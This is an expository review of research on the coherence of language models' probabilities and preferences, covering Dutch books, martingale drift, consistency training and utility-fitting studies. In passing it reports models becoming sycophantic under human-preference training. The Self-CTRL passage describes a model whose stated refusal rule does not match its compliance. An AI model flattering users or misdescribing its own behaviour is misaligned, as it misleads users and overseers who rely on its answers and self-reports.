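Updating also restricts what a forecaster can say before the evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives rain on Saturday a 60% chance today but expects to give it 70%, on average, after seeing tomorrow's weather map. They should already say 70%. The martingale property requires the expected future probability of an event to equal its present probability. It is the law of total probability again, with tomorrow's evidence in place of the hidden cause.

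Violations allow a Dutch book if the bettor knows how the forecaster will respond to each possible map. For example, the bettor buys a ticket on rain for 60 cents and sells one ticket on each map that could appear tomorrow, for 70 cents in total. The ticket on the map that appears pays whatever the forecaster then charges for the rain ticket. Tomorrow the bettor sells the rain ticket back at that price, uses the money to pay the holder of the winning map ticket, and keeps 10 cents whatever the map shows.

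Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, apply a version of this to data in a prompt. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovering when it has no data on either. If the model's average prediction drifts as it fills in patients, it is using results it generated as if they were new evidence.

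Part of the martingale property holds automatically. A left-to-right model assigns coherent probabilities to strings, so its probability of a recovery on line 100 stays the same, on average, as it writes the earlier lines. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that this probability equals the one for line 51. A difference between the two is a contradiction only if someone reads the text as claims about the world.

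The tests used coin flips, numbers from a bell curve and short descriptions of patients, and compared the models with a standard Bayesian calculation. After 50 observed flips, most models behaved acceptably over the next 25, but departures became more common over the next 100. On the bell-curve numbers, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient descriptions. Falck and colleagues give more weight to short sequences because small errors build up over long ones. A 1% chance of going wrong at each step becomes a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps.

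On the coin flips, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training to follow instructions may explain this. These models are old, and *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models update in a Bayesian manner when the prompt contains enough flips of a biased coin. Still, the failures count against Zhu and Griffiths' explanation of human-like errors, because it assumes that order makes no difference.

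Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test of the martingale property to multiple-choice questions and reduced violations by training. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly in one text. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They consider the later stage consistent with a coherent forecaster, but note that a stable average isn't enough to prove the martingale property.

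Even the full martingale property would be weak evidence here. A program could give two random answers and then keep repeating one of its earlier answers, picked at random each time. If 3 of its first 10 answers are "B", the expected share of "B" after the next one is (3 + 0.3)/11, which is still 30%. Once it starts copying, the program satisfies the martingale property exactly, although it has no information about the question. A model that copies its own earlier answers could look coherent for the same reason.

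He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for drift within a model's reasoning. Another model reads the text and rates the belief it expresses at the beginning and at the end. Across many questions, they fit a line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

change = β₁ × (starting belief) + β₀.

A coherent and well-calibrated reasoner would have a slope β₁ of zero. He et al. found positive slopes across forecasting questions, moral disputes and reviews of scientific papers, so models tended to become surer of whatever they already favoured.

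The entrenchment that He and colleagues describe is the better explanation for a positive slope, at least for forecasts. Good reasoning could also produce one, by moving a model's quick answers away from 50% when they are too close to it. But that should make the answers more accurate, and higher slopes went with worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions.

### Theorems and limited bettors

A short calculation can answer each of these questions. Mathematical statements are harder, because coherence requires a probability of 1 for every theorem, however long its shortest proof.

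Checking coherence is hard even for claims built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". Giving such a claim probability 1 is coherent exactly when some assignment of true or false to the statements makes the claim true. 100 statements have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. As Dragonevskiy points out, checking a whole list of probabilities is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

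A reasoner with limited resources can be fully coherent about claims of this simple kind, although Dragonevskiy concludes that any such reasoner can be coherent only to some degree. A forecaster could write down 1,000 random combinations of the basic facts once and answer every later question with the share of combinations in which the claim is true. Each answer would be quick, and all of them would be coherent because they come from one distribution. It is harder to check or repair probabilities that came from somewhere else, or to find combinations that are consistent with a complicated body of knowledge. In arithmetic, this method isn't available, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it follows from the axioms.

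A weaker standard protects the forecaster only against bettors who also have limited resources. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one, logical induction, in 2016. The forecaster publishes prices for mathematical statements every day while a computer slowly proves theorems. It meets the standard if no betting strategy that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. Such a forecaster may give a 10% chance that some very distant digit of π is a 7, although the digit is already determined, because no fast bettor can do better. Its prices become coherent in the limit, but the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

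Dragonevskiy also limits how many propositions a bettor can combine. A bettor limited to two can compare a statement with its negation or with another wording. One limited to three can also test a conjunction or a chain of comparisons. For any fixed limit, a computer can find the best bet in polynomial time. A bettor needs three propositions to beat the committee in which any two members had a 90% chance of disagreeing.

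Some contradictions involve many more probabilities. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win and a forecaster gives each a 0.2% chance. The probabilities add up to 200%, but any 500 of them are coherent, so only a bettor who can bet against at least 501 tickets is sure to profit. Nearly all the experiments described so far used small sets of questions and could not have found an error like this.

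A test that limits the size of a bettor's portfolio also catches different mistakes from one that limits computing time. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and starts from a certainty, and a model's probability falls by one percentage point at each step. A test that tolerates errors of one point would pass every step, yet the model gives the theorem a probability of zero. Someone who knows the whole proof can profit with a single bet, because the model would sell a bet on the theorem for nothing. Anyone else would first have to spend computing time proving the theorem.

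## Whether training on outcomes or on consistency makes models more coherent

After pretraining, developers can train a model's probabilities by scoring each answer against what happened or by penalizing inconsistent answers to related questions. Scoring against outcomes removes one cause of incoherence, because the model no longer has to predict what different authors would say. But each answer is still scored separately, so this method tests whether a proper score makes a model coherent across questions that are not scored together.

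### Rewarding accurate forecasts

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes such a test. The researchers used language models to write about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

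On a news question, the model gives one guess and a probability q that the guess is right. Its reward is

1 + 2q − q² if the guess is right, and

−q² if it is wrong.

Apart from the leading 1, this is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the guess has a chance a of being right, the expected reward is a + 2aq − q², which is highest at q = a, where it equals a + a². The model therefore does best by giving the guess most likely to be right and stating the true chance that the guess is right. On yes-or-no questions, the reward is the ordinary Brier score with its sign reversed.

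The researchers also tried the two parts of the reward separately. A reward for correct guesses alone doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, and the model trained on it ended with a Brier score below zero, worse than if it had stated q = 0 every time. The Brier part alone is proper but gives very little reward on hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.01, compared with 0.11 when correct guesses get the extra point. The model trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% under the combined reward.

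The researchers ran the ten consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues before and after training, on the questions that resolve by 2028. Training did not target any of these checks. The middle columns give the average arbitrage score, where lower is better.

| Check | Before | After | Change | Change on the frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
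| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

Nine of the ten checks improved on the arbitrage score, so some coherence did spread. The overall gain is modest, though. (The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match these detailed results.)

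Greater accuracy probably explains only part of the pattern. A model that became more accurate on every kind of question should have improved on every check, especially the conditional ones, where scores correlated most closely with accuracy among the 2024 models. But scores on the conditional checks improved no more than average, and the largest gains came on "consequence" and "and", which accept a range of answers. The accuracy explanation is hard to test directly because nobody can yet measure accuracy on these particular questions.

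The increase on negation is about as large as the change from answering 60% to both a question and its negation to answering 62% to both, or from 40% to 38%. The second seems more likely, because most guesses on open questions are wrong, so the model learns from the reward to state low probabilities. If that habit carried over to yes-or-no questions, it would push both answers down. The training questions also did little to correct such an error, because fewer than 4% were yes-or-no questions, and an open question such as "Who will become prime minister?" has no negation.

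A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that gains in accuracy depend on the question format too. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the Brier score on open questions from −0.009 to only 0.004, while training on 20,000 open questions raised it to 0.086. Training on open questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts.

### Rewards from human ratings

When people rate a model's answers, nothing guarantees that the ratings form a proper score. Developers usually train the model to maximize the average rating minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. If raters give "yes" a rating higher than "no" by Δ, the probabilities that maximize this total satisfy

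new odds of "yes" = old odds × e^(Δ/β).

The effect on coherence depends on what raters prefer. If they favour whichever answer is more probable and Δ/β = 2, a model that starts with 60% for an event and 40% for its negation moves to 92% and 8%. The model is now overconfident, but the two probabilities still add up to 100%. The same preference makes longer lists of options incoherent. Three options with a probability of one third each, asked about separately, fall to about 6% each, so a bettor who buys a ticket on each is sure to profit.

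If raters instead prefer a model that says "yes", the original 60% and 40% become 92% and 83%, which lets a bettor make a guaranteed profit of 0.37. Ratings can restore the general bias towards "yes" that pretraining on coherent answers removes.

Experiments support parts of this account. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that training on human preferences can make models sycophantic, shifting their answers towards what the user believes. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it was sycophantic. Pres and colleagues also cite findings that language models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can worsen their calibration.

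The overconfidence can be large. Kim and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a short version of MMLU. It answered 61% of the questions correctly, but its average log loss was 5.49, worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving all four options equal probability.

The evidence about coherence itself is weaker. Post-training may explain GPT-4's poor results on Falck and colleagues' coin flips, and Dragonevskiy suspects that human-feedback training caused the Qwen models' misplaced certainty. But neither study isolates the effect of human ratings on coherence.

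The forecasting experiment gives clearer evidence about calibration because it changed only the reward. Rewarding correct guesses alone damaged calibration, while adding the Brier term improved it, including on three benchmarks of factual and scientific questions outside forecasting. This suggests that reinforcement learning harms a model's calibration when the reward does not depend on the model's probabilities.

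### True answers and Bayesian answers

Outcomes are also noisy. If the evidence gives one option a 60% probability and another 40%, the less probable option will be correct in two cases out of five. A developer who can calculate the right probabilities could train the model on them instead.

Qiu and colleagues did this with a task in which a model recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, recommends one, and learns which one the user preferred. The user's tastes stay the same, so an ideal assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of tastes and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2 9B on the ideal assistant's recommendations and another on the users' true choices.

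Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* that the copy trained to imitate the ideal assistant made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices and about a third for the original model. The imitator's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, while the other copy gave 48% and 26%.

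In principle, training on the users' true choices should have been enough. Log loss is strictly proper, so a model that minimized expected log loss on those choices would give the Bayesian probabilities for them. The results differ because training did not come equally close to that minimum in each case.

Tsvilodub and colleagues traced the difference to the models' beliefs about the user and to how the models used those beliefs. A readout of the imitator's internal activity recovered the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user more accurately than a readout of the other copy's. The imitator's recommendations were also about as accurate as its beliefs allowed, whereas the other copy's recommendations did not reflect all the information in its beliefs. Transferring the imitator's beliefs into the other copy improved that copy's recommendations, but not to the imitator's level.

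Andrews reports that the gains from Bayesian training also carried over to new tasks. However, the imitator learned from the assistant's recommendations, not its probabilities, and a recommendation looks the same whether the assistant is 60% or 99% sure of it. Both trained copies put more probability on their chosen flight than the ideal assistant did. The result shows that a model can learn to choose as a Bayesian would, which is not quite the same as stating coherent probabilities.

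### Betting against a model as it trains

The alternative is to penalize incoherence itself. Dragonevskiy did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a loop with four steps:

1. A program fills in templates to make pairs of statements whose logical relation is known, about real or invented things.
2. The model gives its probability for each statement, read from its token probabilities.
3. A bettor places the most profitable bet against each pair.
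4. The training program adds the bettor's profit to the loss and adjusts the model to reduce the total.

For pairs, a simple formula gives the profit on the best bet. It is half the error in the total for a statement and its negation, or half the gap between one statement's probabilities in two question formats. The full loss is

log loss on known facts + λ × profit + μ × (p − t)²,

where p is the model's probability for a statement and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The last term is a Brier penalty, which applies only to statements about real things. The main experiment used λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5.

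Unlike log loss, the betting penalty still gives a strong training signal when errors are small. The bettor's profit is proportional to the error, so the penalty's gradient stays the same size as the error shrinks toward zero.

Dragonevskiy compared ten runs with the full loss with ten that trained only on facts, and tested both on new content.

| | Before training | Facts only | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
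| Median profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit on chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on questions that chain comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The middle column is relevant to training on outcomes. Learning facts under a strictly proper score raised the model's accuracy by 28 percentage points but did not make it more coherent. The change on negation is smaller than the usual variation between runs, but incoherence clearly rose on chains of comparisons. A model can therefore become much more accurate on the questions it trains on while its answers to related questions become less consistent with each other.

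The full loss nearly eliminated the typical violation on negation and more than halved the profit across formats. It did not measurably reduce accuracy on facts, since the difference between 84.8% and 83.2% is within the noise. It also improved coherence on chains of comparisons, which the bets in training did not cover.

### Coherent and useless

In an earlier experiment, Dragonevskiy left out the Brier term and set λ to 1. Two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on chained comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave 50% to everything. In the other, it gave confident answers that agreed with each other but bore little relation to the truth.

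Both leave the bettor no profit. Any coherent forecast does, so a penalty on profit doesn't lead the model to the particular coherent forecasts that, by the theorem of Predd and colleagues, would improve its score. Restoring the Brier term while keeping λ at 1 brought accuracy on chained comparisons back to 95% on average, so the missing term was the main problem.

The Brier term scores a statement and its negation against the same fact, so it might explain all of the improvement. To test this, Dragonevskiy trained with the Brier term and no bettor. The median profit on negation was 0.118, compared with 0.282 for facts only and 0.0015 with the bettor, so a proper score on both sides of a negation removes more than half of the typical violation. Across formats, the Brier term alone brought no improvement, with a mean profit of 0.137, and only the bettor brought the formats closer together.

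Moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones afterwards takes less compute than training the model. On the untrained model, this adjustment raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it across formats from 50.0% to 46.8%. ArbitrageForecaster had similarly mixed effects on accuracy.

### Other models and a bettor that learns

The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The median profit on negation fell almost to zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, because most pairs had become coherent while a minority still allowed large profits. The figure of 0.0015 for Qwen is also a median, so Qwen may have a similar minority of incoherent pairs.

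Dragonevskiy then tested Phi on a Russian phrase for negation that had not appeared in its training. The median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the model trained only on facts and under 0.0001 for the same model on the phrase used in training. What the model learned about negation therefore carried over only partly to the new phrase.

With the same settings, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's median profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and its mean profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed Dragonevskiy's preset standard for stability. Halving λ or raising μ to 0.8 prevented collapse in two runs each, too few to establish that either change works. Dragonevskiy kept the version of each run that scored best on accuracy and coherence combined, and in two of the four runs trained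 only on facts, that was the model before any training.

In all these runs, the bettor was given the relations between the statements. In ordinary text, someone would first have to identify them. Dragonevskiy therefore replaced the formula with a small network that had to divide its stake between four genuine pairs and four decoys, whose claimed relation was false. The network learned to put about 75% of its stake on the genuine pairs, up from 50%. Qwen2.5-1.5B became as coherent with this bettor as with the exact one and kept 83.6% accuracy on facts, but its accuracy on chained comparisons fell to 73.5%. The statements still came from templates, so nobody knows whether the method would work on free text.

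### Training a model to agree with its later answers

Kim and colleagues instead penalize disagreement between a model's earlier and later probabilities for the same question. They had found that a model that answers a question repeatedly changes its probabilities over the first few answers before settling down, so they trained models to give the settled probabilities from the start. The training program estimates the probabilities that the model will give a few answers later, holds them fixed as a target, and applies log loss to the earlier probabilities.

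This training therefore uses a proper score, but it scores the model against its own later probabilities instead of an outcome. Kim and colleagues prove that if the remaining divergence is at most ε, the remaining drift is at most a constant times √ε. Training on one set of multiple-choice questions sharply cut the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on that set and two others.

Accuracy for Llama stayed about the same as when it answered once in the ordinary way. The effect on its probabilities was less clear. Kim and colleagues tried prompts with one or five of the model's own earlier answers on each set of questions, which makes six comparisons between the trained and untrained model. The trained model had the better Brier score in five of the six and the worse log loss in five of the six. A few very confident mistakes could produce that combination, since log loss punishes them much more.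 (The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained model's probabilities came from averaging many answers and the trained model's from one prediction.)

Kim and colleagues say that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. The method adds no information about the world. Betz and Richardson's self-training on artificial languages also had no outside source of truth, but their model could at least draw new conclusions from its own texts.

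### Consistency as a general goal

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each answer separately, but some faults don't show in any single answer. A sycophantic reply may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. They propose scoring sets of answers together, either by adding a penalty for inconsistency to the usual loss or by requiring consistency outright.

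The main practical argument of those who favor training on consistency is that a contradiction is easier to recognize than a right answer. A model can judge whether two replies agree even when nobody can say which is correct. This would also help forecasters, who may wait months for an outcome that provides a single yes or no. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well, so a reward for correct answers is a poor measure of its reasoning. They propose but do not test additional rewards, including rewards for consistency according to Andrews.

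Pres and colleagues accept that training on consistency alone can lead to useless answers, such as replies so cautious that they never contradict anything, and recommend combining it with ordinary training. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs support their concern about consistency alone. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models that researchers had built to study it.

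A consistency reward doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model when its description of its own behaviour matches what it does. If the model says it would refuse a request and then complies, training may teach it either to refuse or to state a looser rule, since both earn the reward. The difference matters a great deal for safety rules, because only the first change stops the model from complying.

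The effect of consistency training also depends on which relations it checks. Andrews proposes penalizing the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book, alongside similar penalties for irrational choices, because this profit is zero only if the whole set of answers is coherent. A model can pass checks on a few chosen rules and still be incoherent. Even with the profit penalty, a model could learn to be coherent only on the kinds of questions in the training set, and Andrews and Paleka et al. both suggest using an adversary that keeps looking for new kinds.

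The most ambitious plan of this kind is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As Potash describes it, an Explainer proposes hidden causes that could account for the evidence, and a Predictor gives the probability of each cause and of the answer under each cause. The system can then average over the causes or have the Predictor answer directly. Only the correct Bayesian probabilities minimize LawZero's training objective, which penalizes inconsistency among the probabilities of the hidden causes.

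That last property, having a unique best solution, would rule out the collapses that Dragonevskiy saw. A penalty for inconsistency isn't enough to produce it, because many sets of probabilities are consistent, so the objective must also tie the probabilities to the data. Even then, training isn't guaranteed to reach that solution. LawZero's researchers expect the Predictor's direct answers to be "potentially incoherent" and average over causes partly for that reason. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this kind of consistency without the special objective, but several other current models did not.

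## Whether the pressure reaches preferences and choices

The last step in the argument from training to coherence goes from probabilities to preferences. A rain forecast can be scored against the weather, but no later event can show that a model was wrong to say it would rather have tea than coffee. Log loss only pushes a model to predict how often authors choose tea, and accurate predictions of many people's choices may not look like the choices of any one person.

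### Three authors and a cycle

Suppose three authors write equal amounts of text and rank three holidays as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Beach | City | Mountains |
| Second author | City | Mountains | Beach |
| Third author | Mountains | Beach | City |

Suppose three authors each have transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Two of them prefer the beach to the city, two prefer the city to the mountains, and two prefer the mountains to the beach. A model that predicts these authors perfectly gives each of those answers a probability of two-thirds. If it always outputs the more likely answer, its preferences form a cycle. The discursive dilemma has the same structure, but it involves verdicts rather than rankings.

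A trader can exploit circular preferences with a money pump. The model starts with a beach holiday and pays $1 each time to swap the beach for the mountains, the mountains for the city, and the city for the beach. It preferred what it got in every trade, but it ends up with the same holiday and $3 less.

As with the restaurant reviews, the model's probabilities are coherent, so the theorem on scoring rules gives no reason to change them. Log loss even penalizes removing the cycle. Lowering the model's probability for the mountains over the beach from two-thirds to one-third would remove the cycle but raise the expected loss by 0.23 nats each time the question came up. Lowering it to one-half would add 0.06 nats.

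A model that samples its answers instead of always picking the more likely one accepts each of the trader's offers two-thirds of the time, so a full circle takes 4.5 offers on average. Sampling also allows a money pump even when the model's preferences contain no cycle. A model that chooses the beach over the city 90% of the time will occasionally pay to give up the beach, and will then usually pay to get it back.

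Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* uses a similar example to argue that the architecture of language models guarantees intransitive preferences. That claim is too strong, because if more than half of the authors share one ranking, the majority follows it on every pair. A majority cycle among three options also requires each option to be somebody's last choice. If people disagree about room temperature only because their ideal temperatures differ, nobody ranks the middle of three temperatures last, so the majority can't cycle. Goldstein also concedes that a model may avoid the problem within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier choices.

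Cycles should be uncommon even among authors whose rankings are unrelated. Three authors can rank three options in 6³ = 216 ways, and only 12 of these (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. A low rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence that a model does more than copy majorities.

Picking the most likely answer can also make written probabilities incoherent. In another of Goldstein's examples, A and B can't both happen, and a model sets prices for three tickets. One pays $100 if A happens, one if B happens, and one if either happens. The model considers three sets of prices, each consistent.

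| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices with a 40% chance of being right | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Prices with a 30% chance | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Prices with a 30% chance | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Likeliest price for each ticket | $30 | $40 | $30 |
| Average price | $21 | $25 | $46 |

A bettor who sells the model the first two tickets at the most likely prices and buys the third from it is sure to make $40. A person unsure which prices were right would use the averages, which are consistent.

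The counterpart for preferences would be to average how much each author values each holiday. Ranking holidays by these averages can't produce a cycle. But people who write that they would rather go to the beach seldom say how much more they would pay for it, and log loss rewards a model for inferring this only if it helps predict the text.

### When reinforcement learning would remove the cycle

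Reinforcement learning can reward a model for what it ends up with. Suppose a model trades in a simulated market where each holiday has a fixed value, and its reward is the value of its holdings plus its remaining cash. Trading once around the cycle lowers the reward by $3, so training discourages it. The fixed values also rank the holidays, so a model that follows them no longer has cyclic preferences.

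Ratings of single answers don't have this effect. If the raters disagree in the same way as the three authors, most of them approve of "beach" when the alternative is the city and of "mountains" when the alternative is the beach. No rating covers all three choices together. Training on these ratings strengthens each preference in the cycle, according to the formula given earlier. If the preferred answer's rating advantage is 2β, each two-thirds preference becomes 94%.

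Developers often train a separate reward model to imitate the raters by giving each reply a single score. This doesn't rule out cycles either, because the score depends on the question as well as the reply. "Beach" can score highly as a reply to one question and poorly as a reply to another. The scores would guarantee a consistent ranking of the holidays only if they depended on the holiday alone.

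Even rewarding a model for trading well might only teach it caution. A model can protect its money by refusing every swap that costs something and still state cyclic preferences when asked which holidays it prefers.

### Preferences with gaps

Even if training removed every money pump, the model might not have a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that preferred options have higher numbers. A utility function requires preferences that are complete as well as transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

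Someone choosing between a job in Paris and a job in London may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. An indifferent person would take the London job if it came with an extra $1,000. Someone with this gap in their preferences may still not prefer London with the extra $1,000 to Paris, even though they prefer it to London without the money.

A trader could try to exploit the gap by getting the person to swap London with the bonus for Paris, and then Paris for London without the bonus. Some philosophers, including Elliott Thornley, argue that the person can prevent this loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up London with the bonus, they would then refuse London without it. This avoids the money pump and leaves their preferences as incomplete as before.

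That policy requires a memory of earlier offers, so a model that receives each offer in a separate session can't follow it. Gaps in its preferences may therefore leave a model more exposed than a person. These gaps are also hard to detect, because most experiments tell the model to answer "A" or "B".

### Choices with prices

Andrews recommends testing preferences with theorems that, like de Finetti's, give a necessary and sufficient condition. Afriat's theorem is about a shopper who buys baskets of goods with various budgets at various prices. If the shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the first is revealed to be at least as good, and such comparisons can form chains. The purchases fit some utility function on which more is better if and only if, whenever basket X is revealed to be at least as good as basket Y, directly or through a chain, X was not cheaper than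 Y when the shopper bought Y.

Here is a small violation:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and kept $2. The purchases therefore reveal a preference for each basket over the other. A trader who buys each basket at whichever day's prices make it cheaper and sells it to the shopper at the other day's prices makes $4 on sales of $20.

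Economists often measure violations with a cost-efficiency index. They relax the test by counting a comparison only if the other basket would have cost no more than some fraction of the budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the violations disappear. It is 0.8 for this shopper and 1 for perfectly consistent choices.

Andrews reports an early experiment in which Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average score for consistency was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. On a $10 budget, a score of 0.997 corresponds to an inconsistency worth about three cents.

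However, the tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and a shopper can get a perfect score by always spending half the money on each good, since this maximizes a utility equal to the product of the two quantities. Andrews expects tests with more goods to be harder, and also cites Wen (2025), in which giving a model an expert role, such as economist, made its choices substantially less consistent.

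Afriat's test doesn't involve beliefs, so for those Andrews uses a condition that the economists Echenique and Saito published in 2015. A buyer spends a budget on tickets that each pay $1 in one state of the world, such as rain. The purchases satisfy the condition exactly when a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money explain them all. The utility function must be concave, which means an extra dollar is never worth more to the buyer when the buyer has more money.

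These purchases violate it:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 12 | 7 |
| $100 | 40 cents | 60 cents | 70 | 120 |

With the small budget, the buyer holds more rain tickets than dry ones even though rain tickets cost more. Given a concave utility, this makes sense only if the buyer believes the chance of rain is at least 60%. By the same reasoning, the purchase with the large budget implies a belief of at most 40%, so no single belief explains both purchases. The purchases still pass Afriat's test, because the buyer could not have afforded the second set of tickets with $10.

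In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had run this test on a language model. The nearest evidence comes from gambles with stated or unknown probabilities. Andrews reports that Tak et al. (2026) tested the axioms behind expected utility and found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used more reasoning tokens. These axioms include completeness, transitivity and independence. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to one between B and C.

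The models also avoided gambles with unknown probabilities. People do the same when they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this preference, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely. Andrews points out that some people consider such caution desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty, so violating these axioms isn't always a fault.

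### Do preferences become coherent with scale?

The best-known evidence for coherent preferences in language models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models, in both orders, and asked each model which outcome it would prefer.

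Among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, the chance of a cycle fell sharply as models grew and was below 1% for the largest. Answers chosen by coin flips would produce cycles 25% of the time. The researchers also fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation. These utilities predicted held-back comparisons more accurately for larger models.

In larger models, the utility of a gamble such as a 50% chance of $100 was closer to the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. This was also true of gambles without stated odds. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for individual candidates winning. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

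Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop value systems in a meaningful sense. The low rate of cycles can't establish this, for the reason given above. They also found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other more, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. We would expect the same result if larger models were just better at predicting the preferences of the people who wrote that data. Copying seems to explain the results on gambles less completely, although text does contain a good deal about how people value chances.

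In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that someone can always fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some, and GPT-5.5 checked that the order was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

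Each model then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. Improving an option shouldn't make a model choose it less often, so the share of wins against each statement should never fall from one rung to the next. If that share is 50% on a ladder's fourth rung and 48% on its fifth, the whole curve for that ladder and statement fails. Each model produced 3,000 of these curves.

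The table gives the share of curves that passed and the share with a statistically clear trend across the rungs, for the six models the researchers tested both ways.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
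| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
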